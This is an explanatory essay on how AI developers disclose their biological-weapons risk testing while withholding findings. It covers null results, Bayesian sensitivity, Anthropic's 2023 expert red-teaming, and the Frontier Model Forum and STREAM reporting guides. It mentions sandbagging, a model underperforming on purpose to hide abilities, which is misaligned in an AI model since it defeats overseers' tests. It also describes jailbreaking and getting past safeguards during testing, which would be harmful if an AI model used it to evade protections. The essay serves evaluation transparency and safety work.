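# Disclosing how AI models were tested for biological weapons risk when the findings are withheld

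## Why the testing process matters when the finding is withheld

Companies that build large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, test them before release for abilities that could do serious harm, including the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A model learns a good deal of biology from the scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions it is trained on, and developers fear that it could guide a person with little training past obstacles that would otherwise have stopped them. In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, defends its attention to this danger and says that every safety framework a leading developer had released by September 2025 refers to it.

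Developers usually publish test results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests that accompanies its release. Government institutes and specialist firms also run tests and publish some of what they learn. Often the public gets a short verdict that the model gives no serious help with biological weapons. The developer withholds the questions and the model's answers because they are hazardous in themselves. Readers outside the company have to decide how far to believe the verdict without being able to check it against the evidence.

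Developers who withhold a finding can still publish a process disclosure, which can state how many hours the testing took, who did it, whether the testers had a version of the model without safeguards, whether they gave it tools or trained it further, and which method they followed. These details help readers judge how likely the testers were to notice a dangerous ability if the model had one, and the finding's value depends mostly on that. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security and so make the use of biological weapons more likely.

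### Reasons for keeping biological findings back

An information hazard is the risk that publishing true information helps someone cause harm. Biology tests contain many such hazards, because a hard question about a laboratory step, published with its correct answer, is instruction in that step. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives as examples detailed information on acquiring chemical or biological weapons, on critical parts of an attack and on little-known features of particular pathogens. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, adds attention hazards, where a report can alert a malicious reader to a misuse of AI they had not considered. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that even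 the techniques testers use to draw dangerous abilities out of a model could be sensitive to share.

There are good reasons to withhold findings, but the same secrecy hides careless tests as well as hazardous ones. McCaslin and colleagues note that Volkswagen manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars, and that Merck obscured worrying data on its drug Vioxx for five years. Most readers have only the public document, but *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that several AI developers share many details of their tests with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Such a body can then publish an attestation, a statement that confirms it has seen the withheld material and gives its conclusions.

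Some experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted want more transparency than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. The evaluator says it has already looked for the danger and found none, and outsiders need the details to review that claim. The argument is stronger for disclosing the testing process than the test content, because a test question with its reference answer is just as dangerous whether or not the model got it right, while an attacker learns almost nothing from the testers' hours and qualifications. STREAM and the Forum's tiers are both meant to separate publishable details from sensitive ones.

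### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum divides biological tests by method. One method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually scored automatically, that a tester can repeat on different models. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed one that poses troubleshooting problems from virology laboratories. Anthropic reports that Claude's score rose within a year from below that of leading experts to comfortably above it, even though the experts answered questions in their own specialities. A null result means that testers did not find a dangerous capability, or an increase in one. On a benchmark, this is a score below a threshold for concern.

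Red-teaming is open-ended probing by people who try to bring out a model's harmful abilities or behaviour. The testers follow up on the model's responses and try another approach when one fails. A null result means that skilled people tried and found nothing they judged dangerous.

An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without an AI model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. Anthropic ran several such trials as written exercises, giving participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with the Claude 4 models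 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors.

Anthropic also ran a small laboratory pilot in 2024 with eight participants, some using Claude and the others only the internet. It saw no evidence of uplift. But the procedures were fairly basic, and everybody did surprisingly well, including those without the model. When the control group already succeeds at nearly everything, a study can hardly detect any help from the model. Anthropic concluded that the pilot gave no strong evidence either way. If it had published only that "a laboratory study found no uplift", the statement would have been true, but most readers would have wrongly taken it as strong evidence that Claude didn't help. Disclosing the number of participants and the difficulty of the tasks prevents that mistake, and neither detail is hazardous.

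### What a success proves and a failure does not

If a model gives one dangerous answer and experts confirm that it is correct, they have shown that the model can produce such an answer. No number of harmless answers can show that it is unable to, because another prompt or a better tool might have succeeded. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a completed task establishes a lower bound on what a system can do, but tests cannot establish an upper bound because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. The strength of a null result as evidence therefore depends on how thoroughly the testers searched for dangerous answers.

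Their example comes from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the vulnerabilities of one common type. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model a new harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and repeated steps. The model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The first score was therefore a twentieth of what the model could achieve.

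A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests alone cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it. The argument concerns what is possible and does not estimate how often real models sandbag.

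Null results can still be informative. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that for misuse by people, testers need only be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do, because abilities that no attacker could reach matter less. Testers who can retrain a model, or who have a version without safety training, have that advantage, at least until someone steals the model or the developer releases it for anyone to download. McCaslin and colleagues add that failing an easy test can be strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. In their invented example, a model scores below the 60% that science undergraduates manage on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the developer, which set that threshold beforehand, concludes that the model lacks expert-level skill. That inference is sound if the model answered as well as it could, but not if it refused half the questions.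 In 2025, the Singapore Consensus judged that current tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

### How far a null result should move a reader

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence on the search exact. Let p be the probability that the reader gave, before hearing the result, to the model's having the dangerous capability. Let s be the sensitivity, the probability that the test would reveal the capability if the model had it. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the probability that the test would report the capability in a model without it. Then:

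P(capable | null) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the probability that the model is capable and the test missed it. The denominator is that probability plus the probability that the model is not capable and the test found nothing.

Suppose a reader starts at p = 0.2, and assume f = 0 because experts check every alarming answer before anyone counts it. A test with s = 0.9 lowers the reader's estimate from 20% to 2.4%. A test with s = 0.3 lowers it only to 14.9%, and a test with s = 0 leaves it at 20%. All three tests produce the same published sentence. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured s for the tests in question.

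A null result multiplies the reader's odds that the model is dangerous by (1 − s)/(1 − f). If a test raises the alarm as often for harmless models as for dangerous ones, s equals f and the odds don't change. The reader's starting estimate also matters. A reader who starts at 50%, perhaps because the model already beats experts on virology questions, is still at 41% after a null result from the test with s = 0.3.

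Treating s as a single number is a simplification. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) defines sensitivity as a function of the level of danger, because testers use different methods to look for severe and mild abilities. A test may be very likely to expose a model that can coach a beginner through textbook methods, but quite unlikely to expose one that could save a trained virologist months of work. A finding of "no serious help" might refer to either kind of help.

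### What the disclosures reveal about sensitivity

**Effort** is the easiest thing to disclose. More hours allow more lines of attack, so s should rise with them. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* reports more than 150 hours of expert testing in 2023, which is a better search than an afternoon's, but it is hard to tell how much better because later hours may repeat earlier ones. There is also no natural stopping point. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, by prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that some further way of improving the model's performance will always exist. It proposes using the effort a motivated bad actor would make as the standard.

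**The testers' expertise** affects s because testers have to know which questions matter and recognise a dangerous answer. A working protocol and a fluent but useless one look much alike to a layman, so a team without specialists can miss real help. It can also mistake nonsense for a threat, which raises f. Testers also need to know how to get answers from a model that tends to refuse, which is a separate skill from knowing biology. In an uplift study, the participants' background determines whose uplift is measured, and a null result for novices is little evidence about trained biologists.

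Limited **access to the model** can invalidate a test. Most released models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and many also have content filters, separate systems that block hazardous requests or answers. If the testers did not get past these defences, their null result reflects the defences rather than the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues complain that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model, weak elicitation or active safeguards. The usual remedy is to test a helpful-only variant, a version of the model with little or no trained tendency to refuse, but this variant can understate the model's abilities. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that scored better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them, perhaps because the training that removed the refusals had also weakened its abilities, and they recommend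 testing both versions. The date of the version also matters, because an early checkpoint (a saved version from some point in training) may be weaker than the released model.

Disclosure of **tools and fine-tuning** shows how far the testers went beyond asking the model questions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) recounts a finding by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, that on certain tasks differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. A reader who knows which model was tested but not what it had to work with may therefore lack the more important fact. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can reveal abilities that prompting does not, and it offers some protection against sandbagging. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model lacks dangerous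 hacking abilities, accepts fine-tuning as support for such an argument but warns that it could fail to bring out a latent ability. The result depends heavily on the training data, so a reader told only that testers used "custom fine-tuning" cannot tell whether the attempt was serious or token.

**A named method** lets readers look up how many questions the test has, how experts score on it, and what its weaknesses are. The name helps only if the developer ran the test as published. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a public multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, to an open-ended format to make it harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but it meant the results could not be compared with scores from the original version.

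None of the five disclosures states s. A clinic can measure a blood test's sensitivity by trying it on patients whose illness another method has confirmed, but AI testers seldom have a model whose dangerous biological abilities have already been established by a more reliable method. Two independent tests with s = 0.3 would both miss a capable model 49% of the time, and two null results would lower the earlier reader's estimate that the model is capable from 20% to 10.9%. But if both tests used the same refusing model, they would probably miss the same things, and the second null result would add little to the first. The disclosures are better at lowering a reader's estimate of s than at raising it, because one bad condition, such as a model that refused throughout, is enough to ruin a test, while even expert testers with long hours and full access may all have tested for the wrong things.

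## Anthropic's 150 hours of expert testing in 2023

On 26 July 2023, Anthropic described how it had tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. Over six months, it had spent more than 150 hours with "top biosecurity experts", who tried to get a model to produce harmful biological information. Anthropic considered the detailed findings too sensitive to publish and gave only general conclusions, so the hour count was the most exact figure it published.

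### What Anthropic published and what it kept back

Anthropic and the experts first defined which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to do harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be to make that possible. An attacker usually needs many correct answers that fit together, so a single alarming reply is weak evidence of danger. The experts then learned to converse with the model and to jailbreak it, that is, to get it to answer despite its training to refuse. They used a purpose-built secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public products. Anthropic advised that such work takes 100 hours or more in a given field, shared between specialists in the subject and in language models.

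Anthropic did not disclose the experts' names or number, the questions, the scores or the version of the model, but it did describe its concerns. It reported that models at the time could sometimes give accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert's level, rarely in most of the areas studied but often in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It described both effects as "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and said the danger might become real within two to three years. Anthropic also said that changes in training and new content filters reduced the harmful output, but did not say by how much.

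Most of what Anthropic reported is a warning, so it hardly matters how long the experts took to get dangerous answers from the model. But the claim that the effects were still small is a partial null result. The length of the search matters for that claim, because a longer search might have found larger effects.

### The same work before the Senate

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had presented the study to a US Senate subcommittee the day before. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023), he said he would describe the findings "at a very coarse level of detail". He testified that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks, and that models could already fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Based on a straightforward extrapolation, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of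 them in two to three years unless developers added safeguards.

Amodei did not tell the senators how many hours the testing took or how many testers took part. He offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one, and said that the officials and research institutes Anthropic had already briefed all found the results "disquieting". The public heard of that reaction only from Amodei, so it is weaker evidence than a statement from the officials themselves would be.

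The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), includes an exchange about who should do the testing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, contrasted Anthropic's world-class experts with a company that had "basically used graduate students" for the same task, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers need very high expertise. He also warned that testers acting in good faith can trust a test and later find that it did not work, so he wanted rules that could change as the science improved. Asked for his main recommendation, he told the senators to focus on 2025 and 2026 for biological risks, with "maybe even some chance of 2024".

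TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that senators of both parties expressed alarm. Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* described Amodei's forecast as a fear that AI could help create bioweapons "in as little as two years". It kept the early end of his range and omitted the condition about safeguards.

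### What the testers added later

In November, *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (Matsakis, 2023) revealed that the testers were Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity research firm. Anthropic declined to tell Matsakis more about the findings. In December, the *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023) described the firm's methods to a Senate forum. Its staff had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote several dozen questions and asked each one at least ten times, because a language model can give a different answer every time. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

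The number of repeats is more informative than the number of hours, because a reader can use it to calculate how likely the testing was to produce a correct answer. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^10. That chance is 65% if the model is right one time in ten, but less than 10% if it is right one time in a hundred. Ten repeats are therefore enough to catch common successes but will usually miss rare ones.

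Gryphon also tested versions of the models that simulated those of several months or a year earlier, using more than a dozen questions "asked 10,000 times", and these versions did significantly worse. Casagrande thought that the same study would probably have found the risk to be low a year earlier, and that models able to give real help might already be available a year later. By his account, even a thorough study that found low risk in 2022 would soon have been out of date.

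Anthropic could safely have published these details about staff, repeats and older versions in July along with the hours, which would have helped readers judge the work.

### Objections to evidence that outsiders could not inspect

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn examined the biological citations in a policy paper on the risks of openly releasing powerful models. 1a3orn judged Anthropic's statements to be the best evidence among them, but complained that they rested on data that "no one outside of Anthropic can even see". This was too strong, since Gryphon's staff had produced some of the evidence and Anthropic had briefed officials, but it was accurate for everyone else. Readers could not tell what Anthropic meant by a "small" effect or how confident it was in its forecast.

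1a3orn also asked whether the experts had spent 150 hours looking for the same information on the internet. This is the most damaging objection, because Anthropic had claimed that models could help a bad actor more than the internet alone but had not reported a controlled comparison. In the same announcement, it listed measuring the advantage over a search engine as a very important future experiment. Casagrande conceded in December that no comparison so far had been large enough to settle the matter. In a small one that his team ran with the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, groups with a language model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than groups with only the internet, but their scientific plans were not significantly different. More hours of questioning the model could not have made up for the missing control group or shown whether written answers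 can replace hands-on laboratory experience. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of past weapons programmes, told Matsakis she doubted that they could.

A SecureBio employee defended the secrecy in the comments on *Propaganda or Science*. The employee wrote that researchers in this field often have evidence they think is too dangerous to share, and that critics should allow for this when judging what the researchers believe. The employee also admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong. 1a3orn replied that an organisation seeking laws on the strength of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach", and should pay trusted opponents to work with it on the evidence. Reporting the number of hours spent on testing is a poor substitute for this arrangement, which would let a sceptic check the reasoning without making the hazardous material public.

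Other organisations still relied on Anthropic's account. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* cites "statements from Anthropic" as evidence of findings similar to those of several published studies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) credits Anthropic with external red-teaming, citing the company's own description of its work with biosecurity experts and its part in a public red-teaming event. These uses are not unreasonable, but they add no independent check. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which reviews six red-teaming exercises including two on Claude, notes that industry teams do not disclose all of their methods.

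### What 150 hours can tell a reader

A simple model of search turns hours into sensitivity. Suppose that a model has a dangerous ability, and that the testers have the same small chance of exposing it in every hour, whatever happened in the hours before. Let λ be this rate of discovery, so that λ = 0.01 means one discovery per 100 hours on average. The probability of finding nothing in h hours is e^(−λh), and the sensitivity s is the remainder:

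s = 1 − e^(−λh)

The table applies this to two rates. Its last column uses Bayes' theorem, as before, for a reader who starts out 20% sure that the model has the ability and then learns that 150 hours of testing found nothing.

| Rate of discovery λ | s after 100 hours | s after 150 hours | Hours needed for s = 90% | Reader's estimate after the null result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per hour | 63% | 78% | 230 | 5.3% |
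| 0.001 per hour | 10% | 14% | 2,303 | 17.7% |

Both rates are invented, and Anthropic published nothing that would let a reader work out the true one. At the higher rate, 150 hours is a good test and Anthropic's advice of 100 hours is a sensible minimum, but at the lower rate a reader learns almost nothing from 150 hours of testing.

If testers find nothing in h hours, the same curve gives an upper limit of about 3/h on their rate of discovery, at the usual 95% level. For 150 hours, the limit is 0.02 per hour. Finding nothing in that time is good evidence against an ability that these testers would expose at least once every 50 hours on average, and much weaker evidence against anything harder to find.

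Blumenthal's contrast between experts and graduate students matters because skill changes the discovery rate, λ. If experts make discoveries ten times as fast, they find as much in 15 hours as the students do in 150. The rate also depends on what the testers are looking for. Gryphon's staff got accurate answers to almost all their questions, so their rate for finding single pieces of expert knowledge must have been high. Their rate for finding out whether a model could guide a beginner through a whole project may have been far lower, even though the public hour count is the same for both.

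**Access** also affects the rate λ. Anthropic had removed the monitoring from the experts' interface, but they still had to learn to jailbreak the model, which suggests that it kept at least some of its trained refusals. A helpful-only variant would have saved them that effort. If a model refuses every question that matters and the experts cannot get around the refusals, λ is zero, and s stays at zero after 150 hours or 15,000. Anyone who assumes a positive rate would then see progress in the curve that had not occurred.

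The rate is unlikely to be constant, because testers learn how to handle a model, which raises λ, and later run out of new ideas, which lowers it. When λ is unknown, extra hours can also be expected to add less than the curve suggests. Suppose the two rates in the table are equally likely. The first 150 hours then have a 46% chance of exposing the ability. If they don't expose it, the lower rate becomes the more likely one, and the next 150 hours have only a 27% chance.

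### Which hours count

Anthropic wrote that it spent the hours "red teaming and evaluating" the model, a phrase that could cover talking with the model, preparing questions and grading answers. Only conversation can bring out new behaviour, but grading can take up much of the time. Forty questions asked ten times each produce 400 answers, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 67 hours to grade them. These figures are hypothetical, but Casagrande's account suggests numbers of about this size. Experts cannot have carefully read every answer from his largest test within the 150 hours. If Gryphon asked each of a dozen questions 10,000 times, there were at least 120,000 answers, and experts would have had at most 4.5 seconds for each. Either software graded the answers or the 150 hours did not include this work.

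It is also unclear whose hours were counted. Anthropic said it spent them "with" the experts, which might mean the length of the joint sessions or the total time everyone spent. Four experts in joint sessions for 150 hours would work 600 hours in total. Matsakis interpreted the figure as the time Anthropic had hired Gryphon to spend. Over six months, 150 hours is about six hours a week, which is rather little for what Amodei called an "intensive study", unless much other work went uncounted.

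If 150 hours is the total for all testers, the number of testers matters. Two testers would have had 75 hours each, and ten would have had 15. Suppose each tester spends the first ten hours learning how to get answers from the model and discovers nothing in that time. Two testers would then have 130 useful hours in total, and ten would have 50. With λ = 0.01, the sensitivity is 73% for two testers and 39% for ten. Ten testers may still do better if they have different specialities, because they are less likely to all miss the same thing.

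### Hour counts in 2025 and 2026

Developers still have no common way of reporting testing hours, although the Frontier Model Forum considers them safe to publish. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) gives no hours for its biological testing, but it includes details that were missing in 2023, such as who took part in its small trials and which versions of Claude they used, one of them a helpful-only variant. Anthropic also disclosed that its expert red-teamers disagreed. Some found that the model knew more about certain aspects of weaponisation, while others thought its plans contained too many critical failures to succeed. Knowing about this disagreement helps readers judge a null result more than another hour count would have.

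Hours are more prominent in tests of safeguards, where testers try to defeat a defence instead of measuring what the model knows. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes content filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many questions. It reports that people tested a prototype for more than 3,000 estimated hours without finding a universal jailbreak. That prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. Anthropic reported similar robustness for the practical version, but on the basis of synthetic tests rather than those hours of human testing.

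The Decoder (2025) reported that in February 2025 one participant in a public challenge broke through all eight levels of Anthropic's safeguards. By then, participants had together spent about 3,700 hours over six days, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. A weakness that turns up once in a thousand hours seems unlikely to be found when only a small team is testing, but a large crowd of users can find it within days.

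Some testers report far fewer hours, such as the 22 that SecureBio reported for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By the formula above, testers with 22 hours need a discovery rate nearly seven times as high to match the sensitivity of 150 hours. Better access or better-chosen questions might raise their rate that much.

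## Two guides to what should be published: the Frontier Model Forum's tiers and STREAM

In 2023, Anthropic had to decide for itself which details of its testing to publish. Two guides for developers appeared in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's guide sorts the details of biological tests by how widely developers can safely share them. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, lists the details readers need to judge a test. The guides agree on most points but not on elicitation, which heavily affects the value of a null result.

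### The Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum published its tiers on 18 March 2025, after discussions with experts about what its member companies should share. Its starting principle was that developers should share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so will not create an information or attention hazard.

Tier 1 is for the public. Developers can publish the research question, the general area of biology, the type of test, the models they tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. They can also describe the participants, including their knowledge of biology and how much they have practiced with the model. Casagrande's description of Gryphon's staff would have fitted in this tier. For a public benchmark, the Forum wants the full methods and results. For a private one, it asks for a single example question, without hazardous details such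 as the name of a virus.

Tier 2 is for "trusted networks", which include government agencies, selected researchers, other AI developers and important suppliers. This tier includes full threat models (descriptions of who might attack and how), in-depth methods and detailed interpretation of the results. It also includes "model enhancements", the Forum's name for elicitation techniques such as fine-tuning or adding a harness. A company's competitors may therefore learn how it tested a model while the public does not.

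Tier 3 is for the developer and, in some cases, a government agency. It covers exploitable weaknesses in a particular model, private question sets, and the training data that made a model better at a biological test. Developers may share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Forum lets the tier for many of these categories depend on the test result. If a model crosses a danger threshold, developers may publish little more than an overall risk level. The experts who want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability would apply this to every category, so they would find it harder to excuse a developer for reporting only "low risk" than for reporting only "high risk".

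### The disagreement over elicitation

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in its footnotes that experts disagreed about whether developers should publicly disclose model enhancements. Many thought they should, but too few agreed for the Forum to put enhancements in Tier 1. As a compromise, the Forum suggested that developers might publish an estimate of the effort, such as the number of hours, or general principles, such as that the model had tools. They would keep anything more specific within trusted networks or to themselves. Readers can easily miss this compromise because the Forum's summary table puts even "High-Level Model Enhancements" in Tier 2.

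There is a good reason for secrecy here, because a technique that brings out a model's best performance in biology for testers may do the same for an attacker. That reason is strongest when the technique worked. If it produced nothing dangerous in testing, it is less useful to an attacker, although it might work on a later model. Enhancements are among the items whose placement may depend on the result, so a developer with a null result could publish more about them and still follow the guidance.

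The compromise gives readers limited help. Suppose one team spends 200 hours rewording its prompts, while another spends 200 hours fine-tuning the model on laboratory protocols and connecting it to scientific databases. If both publish only the hours, they will appear to have searched equally hard. A statement of general principles would show the difference, so it is the more useful half of the compromise. But developers can satisfy it with little detail, since "tool use" could mean a calculator or a suite of research software.

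The Forum represents companies whose models are being tested, and it cites both commercial secrecy and the risk of misuse as reasons for withholding some items. A reader who finds a gap in a system card can't tell which reason explains it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), which appeared nine months after the brief, still describes the tiers as "preliminary thinking across FMF member firms".

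### STREAM's criteria for elicitation

McCaslin and colleagues released version 1 of STREAM in August 2025, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test is meant to measure, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's scores, comparisons with human performance, and the conclusions. A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirements and a full point for adding all or most of the further details. The information has to be in the system card itself, so developers get no credit for facts that appear only in a benchmark's original paper.

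Three criteria deal with elicitation:

| Criterion | Minimum, for half a point | Further details, for the full point |
|---|---|---|
| 3.i Model version | Which versions the developer tested, whether any was identical to the released model, and which had full or reduced safeguards | If nobody tested the released version, an estimate of how its abilities differ from those of the tested one |
| 3.ii Active safeguards | Which safeguards were in place, and whether the testers tried to get around them or used a version without them | Which safeguards each version had, how hard the testers tried to get around them (or why they didn't try), and how far refusals affected the result |
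| 3.iii Elicitation methods | How the testers prompted the model and chose among its answers, and whether they used tools, a harness or fine-tuning | How they designed the prompts, with examples where possible; which tools and harness they used; limits on time or length; other settings; and the data or methods for any fine-tuning |

Criterion 3.i helps readers interpret results from tests run on an early checkpoint. A developer could roughly estimate how the tested and released versions differ in capability by giving both versions' scores on some other test, or by briefly describing the training that came later. A reader who learns that the released model is much stronger will know that a null result applies only to the tested version.

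McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a good answer to criterion 3.ii with an invented developer whose model has three safeguards: training to refuse harmful requests, a content filter, and "unlearning", an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from the model. The developer's red team used 47 jailbreaks, 39 ways around the filter and three ways of recovering the removed knowledge, which it had developed over six weeks in 240 person-hours. The model still refused often on one test, so the team spent another 12 person-hours on methods for that test alone.

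None of this would help an attacker, but readers can use it to judge how thorough the testing was. The 240 person-hours over six weeks amount to one person working 40 hours a week, or an average of 2.7 hours for each of the 89 techniques. The team cannot have spent long on most of them, and one that failed might have worked with more time. If the developer had reported only that its red team worked on the problem for six weeks, most readers would have imagined a much larger effort.

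How testers choose among a model's answers (criterion 3.iii) can greatly change its score. With "best of five", the model answers each question five times and the testers count only the best answer. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random will score about 25% with one attempt per question and about 76% with best of five. A reader who doesn't know that the developer used best of five may mistake lucky guesses for knowledge. Testing with single attempts can instead understate a model's ability, because it will usually miss a correct answer that the model gives only one time in five.

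The full point for criterion 3.iii also requires some description of any fine-tuning, so the phrase "custom fine-tuning" alone would not earn it. This requirement is STREAM's most direct conflict with the Forum's advice, which is to share details of fine-tuning only within trusted networks and to keep the training data private.

### Attestation in place of sensitive details

Fully answering these criteria could reveal hazardous information, such as a jailbreak that still works. McCaslin and colleagues let developers omit sensitive details without losing credit, as long as they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and that party provides an attestation. When only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous, the independent party should attest that it was.

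This rule removes much of the conflict between the guides. A developer could keep its elicitation techniques within the Forum's trusted networks and still earn full credit under STREAM. Government agencies already belong to those networks, so the main difference under STREAM is that an agency would also tell the public what it concluded.

The value of an attestation depends on how readily the outside party gives one, so readers need to know something about that party's standards as well as its verdict. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader is 20% sure that a model is dangerous, and thinks the developer's test is equally likely to be a good one with a sensitivity of 0.9 or a poor one with a sensitivity of 0.3. A null result lowers the reader's estimate to 9.1%. Now suppose an institute that approves 90% of good tests and 30% of poor ones has reviewed the elicitation and approved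 it. The reader should now be 75% sure that the test was good, and the estimate falls to 5.9%. If the institute approves every test it reviews, the estimate stays at 9.1%.

McCaslin and colleagues do not prescribe wording for an attestation. An institute might confirm that it received the prompts, that its staff read them, or that its staff judged them as good as any a capable attacker would devise. Only a statement about the prompts' quality gives readers much reason to raise their estimate of the test's sensitivity. STREAM also gives little guidance on the outside party's own access to the model, which the AEF-1 standard for evaluators covers.

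### What version 1 leaves out

Version 1 of STREAM covers benchmarks but not red-teaming or uplift studies, so it would not have covered Anthropic's 150 hours of expert probing. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of their criteria to matter for red-teaming and uplift studies too, but warn that meeting them would not be sufficient.

For uplift studies, STREAM offers only preliminary advice, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. Researchers should disclose how they recruited participants, what training in AI the participants had, whether the model had safeguards, and which effects the study was too small to detect. Many interviewees reported that participants often use the AI less than researchers expect, which would make a study less likely to reveal uplift. Many also considered written tasks a highly dubious substitute for a realistic attempt. That criticism applies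 to the written exercises in Anthropic's uplift trials, although those trials did find an effect.

McCaslin and colleagues intended to update STREAM as testing methods matured, but a second version does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. Other guides have begun to cover related topics. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers the type of experiment that most uplift studies use. Evaluation Cards, a community project that collects AI test results from many fields, asks developers to disclose details such as the harness version and the "reasoning budget", a limit on how much a model may work through a problem before answering.

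### Three system cards from 2025

Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti, who had all worked on STREAM, used it in October 2025 to grade three system cards. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, covers the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three cards came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. The researchers chose them partly because they were among the most detailed available, so the rest of the industry's reporting was probably worse.

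For most tests, two of the three graders worked independently and wrote down their reasons, and then all three met to settle disagreements. Because time was short, only one grader made the first assessment of the Gemini report. The graders sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment before finishing, and released the individual grades with the paper. These steps matter because the graders had helped to write the standard, and they admit that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

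For 16 of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report met the minimum for some test. (STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as the sets for human and automated graders.) Eight of the 16 earned full credit for at least one test. These totals use the best result for each criterion across the three reports, and no single report came close to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic managed at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19.

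None of the reports met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the developer's conclusion. The developers may still have disclosed some details of elicitation, because earning even half a point requires every item in the minimum. A developer that describes its prompts and tools but not how it chose among the model's answers scores zero, the same as one that describes nothing.

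If the companies followed the Forum's advice, we would also expect this gap in elicitation details. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belong to the Forum, and its tiers were already public when these reports came out. Reed and colleagues don't claim to know the companies' reasons, but suggest that developers may have worried about helping attackers or revealing commercially valuable information. They recommend attestation in either case.

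Some of the other omissions are harder to explain by the danger of publishing the details. The Claude report describes a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons and the steps of weaponisation. Readers cannot tell whether the questions test factual knowledge or planning, and a poor score would mean something different in each case. Publishing one question with the hazardous parts removed would have shown which they test.

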